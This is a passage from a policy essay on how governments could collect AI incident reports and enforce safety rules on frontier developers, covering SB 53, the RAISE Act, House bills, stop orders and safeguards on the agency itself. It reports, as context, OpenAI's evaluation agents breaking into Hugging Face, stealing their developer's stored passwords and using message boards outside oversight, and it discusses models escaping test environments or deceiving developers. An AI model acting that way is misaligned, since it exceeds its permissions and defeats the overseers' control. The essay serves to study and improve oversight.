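Developers send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services through a portal that the public can also use (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The office must review developers' reports and may send them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The section has no procedure for warning other developers.

The definition of an incident is narrow. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, stolen weights count only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for a year, the developer might never have to tell the state. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

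In the first big test of California's AI safety law, the state concluded that a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California then had to get its information more slowly, through an investigation that the attorney general opened in September and a subpoena to OpenAI about its security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company in November (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

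In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 so that it would cover models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But OpenAI's proposed definition covers only conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' theft of OpenAI's own stored passwords, which is the kind of failure a security agency most needs to hear about.

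On 18 November, California published recommendations that included wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) had also concluded in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, but it may cover few of them, since even the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify for reporting.

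New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Reports must include the same four facts as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An earlier New York State Senate text defined incidents to include any theft of model weights that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Lawmakers amended that definition when they brought the Act closer to California's law. The change made compliance simpler but the law less useful for security. Illinois has also passed an incident-reporting law (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*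 (2026)).

### The House reporting bill

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal reporting bill on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report dangerous events and abilities to the Commerce Department within seven days, or sooner if the danger was imminent or continuing. By July, the bill had not moved past a House committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

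The bill's triggers for reporting are much better than California's. They include theft of model weights, attempted theft that could credibly have succeeded, and a model trying to evade oversight or get access it shouldn't have. A developer would also have to report a near miss if only luck, not its own safeguards, prevented serious harm. The maximum penalty is $2 million per day of violation.

The bill's seven-day reporting deadline might have made a difference in the summer. If the seven days had started with OpenAI's message-board alert of 27 June, a report would have been due on 4 July, four days before the agents set up the new board from which they attacked Hugging Face. But the period starts only when a developer knows or reasonably believes that something reportable has happened, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue. The bill also excludes behaviour that a company deliberately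 provokes in a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued about whether that exclusion covered a hacking exercise.

The bill's largest gap is that the Commerce Department could share reports only with other government agencies. Congressional leaders would hear about the most dangerous incidents within 48 hours, but a rival company with the same flaw might not be told.

The FRONTIER Act would set a 72-hour reporting deadline. Three of its four reporting triggers don't require any harm to have occurred, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. A separate bill that Moran sponsors with Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would combine incident reports with a power to shut down models (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)).

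### How a report should travel

The duty to report an incident urgently should depend on what happened, not on whether anyone was hurt. Companies should urgently report three kinds of event: the theft or serious attempted theft of model weights, a model getting out of its test environment, and the failure of a safeguard that other developers also use. They could report less serious anomalies in a monthly batch. A developer running tens of thousands of agents will see strange behaviour every day, and an agency that received a report of each case immediately would soon stop reading them.

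For urgent events, a phone call within a few hours and a written report within 72 hours seem about right. These deadlines are meant to help other developers. They are too slow to help the victim, since a thief can copy 2 terabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit connection in 27 minutes. Early reports will contain mistakes, so companies need to be able to correct them without penalty, as the House bill would allow.

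The report should cover what happened, when, which systems were involved, whether the danger continues and what others should look for. Commercial information should go in a separate annex that only the officials handling the case can open. An agency engineer then checks the report against the developer's evidence before the agency issues any warning, and inspectors can later compare the report with the logs they see in audits.

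Some dangers build up without an incident, so ARI proposes quarterly confidential filings on how far a developer has automated its own AI research, with important changes reported within four business days. California already requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, although outsiders struggle to tell which developers must file them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identifies OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer as of January.

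The agency should regularly publish figures on the number and type of incidents, their causes and how long repairs took. It can publish more about a particular case once everyone has fixed the flaw.

### A stolen-weights case, hour by hour

Suppose an intruder uses an unknown flaw in a supplier's product to copy part of a developer's model. Five other developers use the same product. The times below are ambitious but possible for an agency with engineers on duty at night.

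| Time | Step | Facts passed on | Details removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The developer confirms the theft | None outside the company | Not applicable |
| Hour 2 | It phones the agency | The product, how staff noticed, whether copying continues | Launch date, customers, prices |
| Hour 5 | An agency engineer checks the evidence over a secure link | Enough of the logs to confirm that others may be exposed | Weights, training methods, unrelated logs |
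| Hour 6 | The agency alerts the supplier | A full account of the flaw, so that the supplier can repair it | The developer's name and the model |
| Hour 7 | The agency warns all six developers | The product and version, signs of intrusion, a temporary fix | The victim's name, the model's size and abilities, the method of attack |
| Hour 8 | The agency briefs the FBI and intelligence agencies | The victim's name, what the thief took, times and network addresses | Commercial plans |
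| Hour 24 | Each developer replies | Whether it was exposed and has applied the fix | Any effect on its product schedule |
| Hour 72 | The victim files its written report | The cause, the damage, dates for repairs | Commercial details, which go in the annex |
| After the repair | The agency tells the public | The type of weakness and how many developers fixed it | Anything that would help someone repeat the theft |

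The other developers can protect themselves without knowing the attack method, which is the most dangerous information to circulate. If each of five recipients had a 2 per cent chance of leaking it before the repair was ready, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵). A skilled engineer may still work out the flaw from the temporary fix, so the supplier has to finish the repair quickly.

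The warning also goes to the victim, so that the list of recipients does not reveal which company it is. This is still weak protection with only six developers, because each of the other recipients knows that the victim is one of five companies, and gossip may identify it. The agency should treat anonymity as a courtesy to the victim and rely on removing the commercial details to protect competition.

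### Direct sharing and the Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies had signed a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Just Security reports that the Forum has facilitated several information-sharing efforts, but little is public about how many warnings members have exchanged or whether any prevented harm. The best evidence about the limits of this sharing is still the Forum director's testimony about distillation.

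Direct sharing between companies has several advantages. Engineers who know the same kind of system can solve a problem in less time than an official would need to understand it. Felstead includes near misses among the things developers could usefully tell each other, and staff may discuss those more freely with a counterpart at another company than with a regulator. Direct sharing also keeps a list of every company's weaknesses out of a government database.

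But the Forum reaches only its members. It can't check that a member has told it everything, so a company can leave out embarrassing facts. The law should allow developers to contact each other immediately and require them to send the agency the same facts, so that the agency can warn everyone else.

### Confidential reports in aviation

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), incident reporting contributed to major safety improvements in aviation and nuclear power. Each industry changed its practices after an accident that an earlier warning might have prevented.

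In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling TWA's pilots.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics write to NASA, whose analysts may phone them for more detail. The analysts then remove the names, alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and put the anonymous account in a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

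NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year and, by its own account, has never exposed a reporter's identity. A joint government and industry safety team estimated that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Better cockpit warning systems and training also contributed, so how much of the fall came from reporting is unknown.

Collecting information is also useless if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there 15,214 times since October 2021, and extremely close in 85 of those cases. The FAA had this data but had not moved the helicopter route.

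An AI agency could copy aviation, where NASA takes confidential safety reports from pilots and the FAA handles enforcement. CAISI could take confidential reports from individual engineers and leave enforcement to a different body. Companies would still have their own duty to report, just as airlines must report accidents whatever their pilots tell NASA. Confidential reporting would work less well than in aviation because an account of an unusual training run may identify the company even without naming it.

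### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered little damage. Nobody made sure that operators elsewhere learned from the incident. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with a reactor at nearly full power, and part of its core melted.

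US nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies inspects each plant and grades it from one to five. The chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade can raise the plant's insurance premium. The institute also circulates lessons from incidents, and its inspectors check that plants have acted on them.

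A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per year of operation in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Over the same period, the plants' output rose from about 56 per cent of their maximum to almost 90 per cent. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit for these improvements, because federal regulation also tightened after the accident and electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep plants running.

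Peer pressure also needed a regulator's backing. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the institute's next criticism helped force out the company's top executives.

AI developers have some of the same motive as nuclear power companies to help each other with safety, since a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But most power companies had their own territories, so they lost no customers by helping each other. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would see things worth billions of dollars to OpenAI. Employees of other AI companies could safely review how a company handled a past incident, but the agency's own staff should inspect the models and the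 research.

### Trade secrets

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main case on how far the government can pass on a company's secrets. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and it objected when a new law let the agency use the data to assess rivals' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Whether the government owed compensation depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

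- Before 1972, the law did not guarantee confidentiality, so there was no taking.
- From 1972 to 1978, the law promised to protect data marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing them against that promise could be a taking that required payment.
- After 1978, the law warned companies how the agency might use their data, and Monsanto chose to submit it in return for permission to sell its products.

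An AI statute should specify in advance what information the agency may share with other developers. It should also explicitly authorise the agency to share that information, because federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime.

Advance notice may not be enough. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The lead opinion rejected the argument that tobacco companies had traded their secrets for the right to sell cigarettes. A developer that needs a licence to train a model looks more like Monsanto, while one that only has to file reports looks more like the tobacco companies. The facts in a good security warning, such as a flaw in a supplier's product, are seldom valuable secrets. A company's business may well depend on a training method, however, so the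 agency should almost never pass one on.

### Speech, self-incrimination and lawsuits

The First Amendment limits what the government can make companies say. Courts generally accept duties to report facts to a regulator, but are more suspicious of duties to publish opinions. In 2024 an appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. An AI agency could probably require a company to report when a model left its test environment, but a requirement to publish the company's views on whether AI might cause a catastrophe would be more open to legal challenge.

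Companies can't refuse to report by claiming the right against self-incrimination, which belongs only to people. An engineer questioned about a possible crime can refuse to answer, but the agency could then ask the Justice Department to approve an order that compels the testimony and bars prosecutors from using it against the engineer.

Lawsuits are probably a bigger deterrent to candour. The House bill would keep reports out of any civil or criminal case against the developer that filed them, though plaintiffs could still prove their case with other evidence. This is reasonable, but the bill would also stop any government from using the information "to regulate" the developer or to take enforcement action. Officials could still use it to prevent a risk to public safety, but a company might argue that an ordinary order to improve its security counted as regulation. A better rule would follow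 aviation's example and protect companies that promptly report honest mistakes from fines, while still letting the agency order repairs.

### Leaks from the agency

An agency that collects reports of every developer's weaknesses would be an attractive target for hackers. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that advises others on security. The system held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their vulnerabilities. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken data, but it had to warn companies that the hackers might have seen it.

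The safest approach is for the agency to hold less information. As in an audit, officials can read the most sensitive evidence on the developer's own systems. They can then keep a short record of what they saw and delete technical details once the flaw is fixed. The House bill and SB 53 both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which keeps the reports from journalists and competitors but doesn't protect them from hackers.

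### Whistleblowers

A reporting duty works only if somebody notices when a company ignores it, and that person will often be an employee. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the Act, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who runs a data centre and discovers a theft may not qualify, and contractors don't. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting something illegal, but many dangerous practices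 in AI are still legal.

A federal statute should cover a developer's current and former staff and contractors, and void any agreement that stops them from talking to the agency. It should also give them a secure way to report, since an employee who sends classified or secret technical material to the wrong person can cause the leak they fear. The agency's duty engineer could also take these reports. With this system in place, a worried member of the OpenAI team that saw an agent using a message board in late May could have told someone outside the company whose job was to follow up.

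## Enforcing orders and limiting the agency

A tip from an employee or an audit that finds faults is useful only if the agency can make the company act on it. Companies will fix most faults once they see the evidence, but they may resist repairs that would delay a launch or orders they think are wrong. Any penalty that works on a careless developer could also be used to punish one that had annoyed the president, so Congress has to design the agency's powers and their limits together.

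### From a repair notice to a lost licence

The table sets out a possible sequence for an American agency. No federal law provides it yet, and the periods are suggestions.

| Step | Who decides | What the agency must show | Speed | Where the company appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair notice | The lead inspector | A specific fault, measured against a published standard | Same day, with 48 hours to 90 days for the repair | A review panel in the agency, then a federal court |
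| Closer monitoring | The head of enforcement | A missed deadline or a misleading report | About a week | The same panel, then a federal court |
| Fine | A federal judge and, if either side asks, a jury | That a violation more likely than not took place | A year or more | A federal appeals court |
| Temporary stop | The agency's head, on engineers' written advice | Reasonable grounds to expect grave harm before a slower step could work | Hours | A federal court, within days |
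| Loss of permission to train or release | The agency's head, after a formal hearing | Clear and convincing evidence of repeated or very serious violations | Months | A federal appeals court |

The agency should be able to skip milder enforcement steps when necessary. A company that hides a theft of model weights, for example, has already shown that an order to fix its security won't be enough. A temporary stop order requires less proof than a permanent ban because the agency has to act quickly, but this lower standard is acceptable only if the stop is short.

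An appeal should not automatically suspend a repair notice, or companies could delay repairs for months by appealing. If a fault exposes the model's weights, the company should fix it first and argue afterwards, because the repair is usually cheap. A relocation order can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a court should be able to pause it while deciding the appeal.

Enforcement would take more steps if an industry-funded SRO were in charge of it. In Thomas's design, a disputed finding first goes to a settlement process meant to fix the problem. If that fails, the company gets a formal decision, which it can appeal to the SRO's board, then to the government supervisor and then to a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests, and the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines. Three appeals are reasonable in a dispute about monitoring, but they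 would defeat the purpose of an emergency stop unless the order stayed in force while the company appealed.

Taking away a company's permission requires a licensing law, which the United States doesn't have. Even with such a law, companies may not believe that officials would use it. In 2002 prosecutors convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm collapsed, reducing the number of large auditors from five to four. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. There are only about six leading AI developers, and some supply the government, so officials would hesitate to close one. Congress could make the threat more believable by licensing training, internal use and release separately. A developer that lost its permission to train larger models could then keep selling its existing ones.

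### Fines and the right to a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court limited the power of federal agencies to impose fines by themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. The agency tried the case before an in-house judge and fined Jarkesy and his firm $300,000. The Court ruled 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury trial.

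The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in "suits at common law", the kind of case that English courts of law heard in the 18th century. The majority reasoned that only those courts could impose a money penalty meant to punish, and that the charge closely resembled ordinary fraud. An exception lets agencies decide some disputes over "public rights" without a jury, but the majority held that it didn't cover this case.

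The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 decision that had let a workplace safety agency fine employers in-house. The majority distinguished that case because Congress had created detailed technical duties with no equivalent in common law.

An AI agency would have cases on both sides of this line. Lying to inspectors resembles fraud, so a company fined for it could probably insist on a jury. Letting one employee copy the weights without a second person's approval is more like the violations in *Atlas Roofing*. Companies would fight over the cases in between, because a duty to take reasonable care of a dangerous model resembles the old common-law claim of negligence. The statute would be safer if it required the agency to sue in federal court for every large fine. Under a 1987 precedent, the jury would decide whether the company had broken the law and the judge could set the amount.

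That could take years, but *Jarkesy* concerns penalties and doesn't stop an agency from ordering repairs, monitoring or a halt without a jury. The agency can use those orders to deal with a present danger and sue for fines later.

### What a 3 per cent fine would deter

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Four such quarters would make $68 billion a year. A maximum fine of 3 per cent, the rate in the European Union's AI Act, would therefore be:

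0.03 × $68 billion = $2.04 billion

American penalties are much smaller. California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at that rate. The House reporting bill's penalty of $2 million a day is roughly 1 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue.

Whether a maximum fine of about $2 billion is enough depends on what a company gains by breaking the rules. Suppose a developer of this size releases a model three months early by skipping a security repair. Suppose also that half of any extra revenue is profit, and that the agency has a 50 per cent chance of catching the company and winning the maximum fine. The expected fine is then $1.02 billion.

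| Extra revenue from the lead | How long it lasts | Extra profit | Does the fine deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Three months | $0.4 billion | Yes |
| 5 per cent | A year | $1.7 billion | Only if the company is almost certain to be caught |
| 20 per cent | Three months | $1.7 billion | Only if the company is almost certain to be caught |
| 20 per cent | A year | $6.8 billion | No |

Whether a 3 per cent fine deters an early release depends on how much of the company's advantage survives once rivals catch up. The fine is a serious deterrent if customers switch back within weeks, but it becomes an expense worth paying if they sign yearly contracts or if the early model helps the company build its next one. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third. At that rate, reaching the next quarter's revenue a full quarter early would add about $8 billion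 in one quarter, although an early release would rarely speed up growth that much.

The agency should not rely on fines alone, because nobody outside the companies has good data on how long a lead lasts. If a developer saved three months by skipping a repair, an order delaying its next release by three months takes away most of the advantage, and no official has to put a price on it. Such an order works less well if the company has already used the model for its own research.

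Penalties for individuals could also help. Thomas suggests that employees who sign off on a company's safety evaluations could need a licence from the SRO. An engineer who could lose that licence would have a strong reason to refuse to sign a false evaluation, even if the fine didn't deter the company.

### Two designs for a stop order

Some American regulators can stop dangerous work immediately and defend the decision afterwards. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out on the spot. The aviation regulator, the FAA, can immediately suspend an airline's certificate. The airline then has 48 hours to challenge the claim of an emergency before a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which must rule on the challenge within five days.

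Other regulators have to persuade a judge first. If a workplace safety inspector finds an imminent danger and the employer won't fix it, the Labor Department has to ask a federal court for an order. The judge can grant one without hearing from the employer, but it can last no more than five days.

A judge can act within a day, so the main difference between the two designs is usually the time needed to prepare the case. If the agency must go to court first, its lawyers have to gather evidence that will convince a judge who has never seen the system, while the danger continues. OpenAI's agents took only three days to get from their first message on a new board to Hugging Face's servers.

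Whether the agency should act before a court rules also depends on the cost of a mistaken order. If a model brings in half of that $68 billion a year, stopping it for five days would cost about $470 million in sales. Acting first, rather than waiting those five days for a court, would be worthwhile only if the chance of a $1 billion disaster in that time was above about 47 per cent. For a $100 billion disaster, the threshold falls to about 0.5 per cent. This calculation leaves out the harm to users, but it suggests that the case for acting first depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. The case is also much stronger for a model in training or testing, since stopping it cuts off no customers.

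It would make sense to let the agency stop a model for up to seven days on its own authority, and to require court approval for anything longer. The agency would have to prove its case at a hearing, closed to the public if necessary. The short limit is more important because the president controls the agency's leadership. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last 45 days, which is too long to wait for an independent decision.

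A power to act first also doesn't guarantee that officials will use it. In March 2019, the FAA didn't ground the Boeing 737 MAX until three days after the second crash, when most other countries' regulators had done so.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could seek to block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

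Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case in court, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A sensible judge would probably consider that anyway, but a company's lawyers could argue that Congress had left it out on purpose. The draft's refusal to let judges defer to the agency is a bigger problem. Judges already interpret statutes for themselves, but they normally give some weight to an agency's technical findings. Under the draft, a judge with no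 background in AI would have to decide afresh whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

The draft would also prevent Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, according to Hashim. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they checked could pay them. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Commerce would then struggle to gather the evidence the court would require.

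Hashim found improvements on the FRONTIER Act in the draft, including good provisions on company security and dealing with containment failures. But the draft's stop order is much weaker than the power Amodei called for in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed an FAA-style power to block or reverse releases, with protection against political favouritism. The FAA acts first, whereas the draft's procedure is closer to the one for workplace safety. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, made the same comparison.

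In a response that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino defended the principle of requiring a court order. He wrote that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, and promised clearer wording on state laws.

Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers, which is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's report that it would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, officials could still send another letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June, and so avoid the slower, fairer procedure that the draft would give Anthropic.

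Mowshowitz thinks a model should be taken offline before any dispute over the order is argued, and that a formal procedure would be much better than the improvised one used on Fable 5. He accused the company of putting its business interests first. That is plausible, but a company that the government has twice punished without much explanation also has good reason to want a judge involved early. Limiting the agency's own orders to seven days would address most of that concern.

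Anthropic later moved further on state law. In his November essay, Amodei argued that a federal bill should mainly be a floor that states can exceed, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the essay at length. Under such a bill, a state could still act if a federal agency refused to.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

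In early March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws because of a dispute over military and surveillance uses of Claude. Congress had written those laws to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. A federal court in California ruled in August that one of them was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

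The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer, since they all issue updates and train their models to refuse some requests. An official with a power this broad can therefore choose whom to use it against. An AI agency's statute should list the dangers that justify each order and forbid the agency from acting because of a company's public statements or its refusal to sell something to the government.

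Written reasons would not have been enough to prevent the dispute. Both laws already required officials to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, even though the Pentagon had one available: it could have stopped buying Claude. Written reasons are useful mainly when a judge can quickly test them against the evidence. The California court suspended one designation within weeks, but neither court gave its full ruling for at least five months, which is a long time for customers to be unsure whether they may use a product. An AI statute should send every challenge to one court and set a deadline for its ruling.

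End dates would have helped more. If a designation lapsed after 90 days unless officials produced new evidence, the Pentagon would have had to justify this one again in June and September. The same rule should apply to any order by an AI agency that restricts a company, except a simple repair notice.

### The unpublished review framework

In August 2026 the White House agreed on a framework with leading AI companies for reviewing their models before release. The White House decided not to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from press reports. Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*) reported that developers can voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days, and that several officials would run the review instead of a single agency. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security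 risks, but according to Nolan's source nobody has clearly defined either term. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using tests that may be classified.

Because the review is voluntary, a company has no order to appeal against. But after the events of June, a developer may not feel free to refuse, and customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That seems a fair description if companies believe that refusing would lead to an export-control letter.

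The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could publish which models it covers, who reviews them, how long a review may take and what happens if a model does badly. Smaller developers need those facts to plan a release. Those that publish their weights appear to face particular difficulty, because the framework seems to leave out open models and they don't know whether they could submit one anyway.

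Published rules should also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline for testing a model. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if the government had not finished testing it by then. That stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it makes the review depend on the agency having enough staff to finish in time. The agency could instead get one short extension if it explained to a court what remained to be tested.

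Nolan also cites a report that models under review would stay in high-security environments, with limits on access even for the developer's own employees. This is a good precaution against theft and risky internal use. It would also let the government control a company's most valuable product for a month under rules that outsiders can't read.

### Watching the agency

An inspector general, the internal watchdog that most large federal agencies have, could read the AI agency's files and check whether it treats similar companies alike. But the president can dismiss inspectors general too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Congress should therefore also give its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office,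 the same access to the agency's files. The head of that office serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot remove them.

The law should also bar the agency from sharing models and findings from its audits with other parts of the government. Without such a barrier, if the agency had taken a copy of Claude for testing during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, officials could have used it for the surveillance work that Anthropic had refused to do. An intelligence service might also want to exploit a software flaw that a model found during a test, even though the agency ought to warn the software's maker.

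Census law offers a model for such a barrier. Officials may use census answers only for statistics, and an employee who discloses them can go to prison for up to five years. But Congress lifted this protection during the Second World War, and the Census Bureau helped the government locate Japanese Americans. An AI agency's legal limits could be lifted too, which is another reason for it to test models on the developer's premises instead of holding copies.

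The agency also has to meet the security standards it enforces. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which kept the files from federal background checks, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. Its inspector general had warned about weak security for years and in 2014 had recommended that the office consider shutting down systems without valid security approval, but the office left them running.

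The statute could require an outside team to try to break into the agency every year. If the team succeeded, the agency would automatically lose the right to keep developers' sensitive material on its own systems until it had fixed the fault, though inspectors could still read that material at the companies. This would be a stronger safeguard than a warning, which managers can ignore, or a fine, which would only move taxpayers' money within government.

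These safeguards mostly restrain an agency that does too much. They offer less protection against a president who wants it to leave a favoured company alone, because since 1985 the Supreme Court has generally treated an agency's decision not to enforce the law as beyond judicial review. Congress can narrow the agency's discretion by requiring it to issue a repair notice for every fault above a certain grade and to publish an explanation whenever it closes a serious case without a penalty. It could also let state attorneys general sue to enforce the federal rules, as the FRONTIER Act would.
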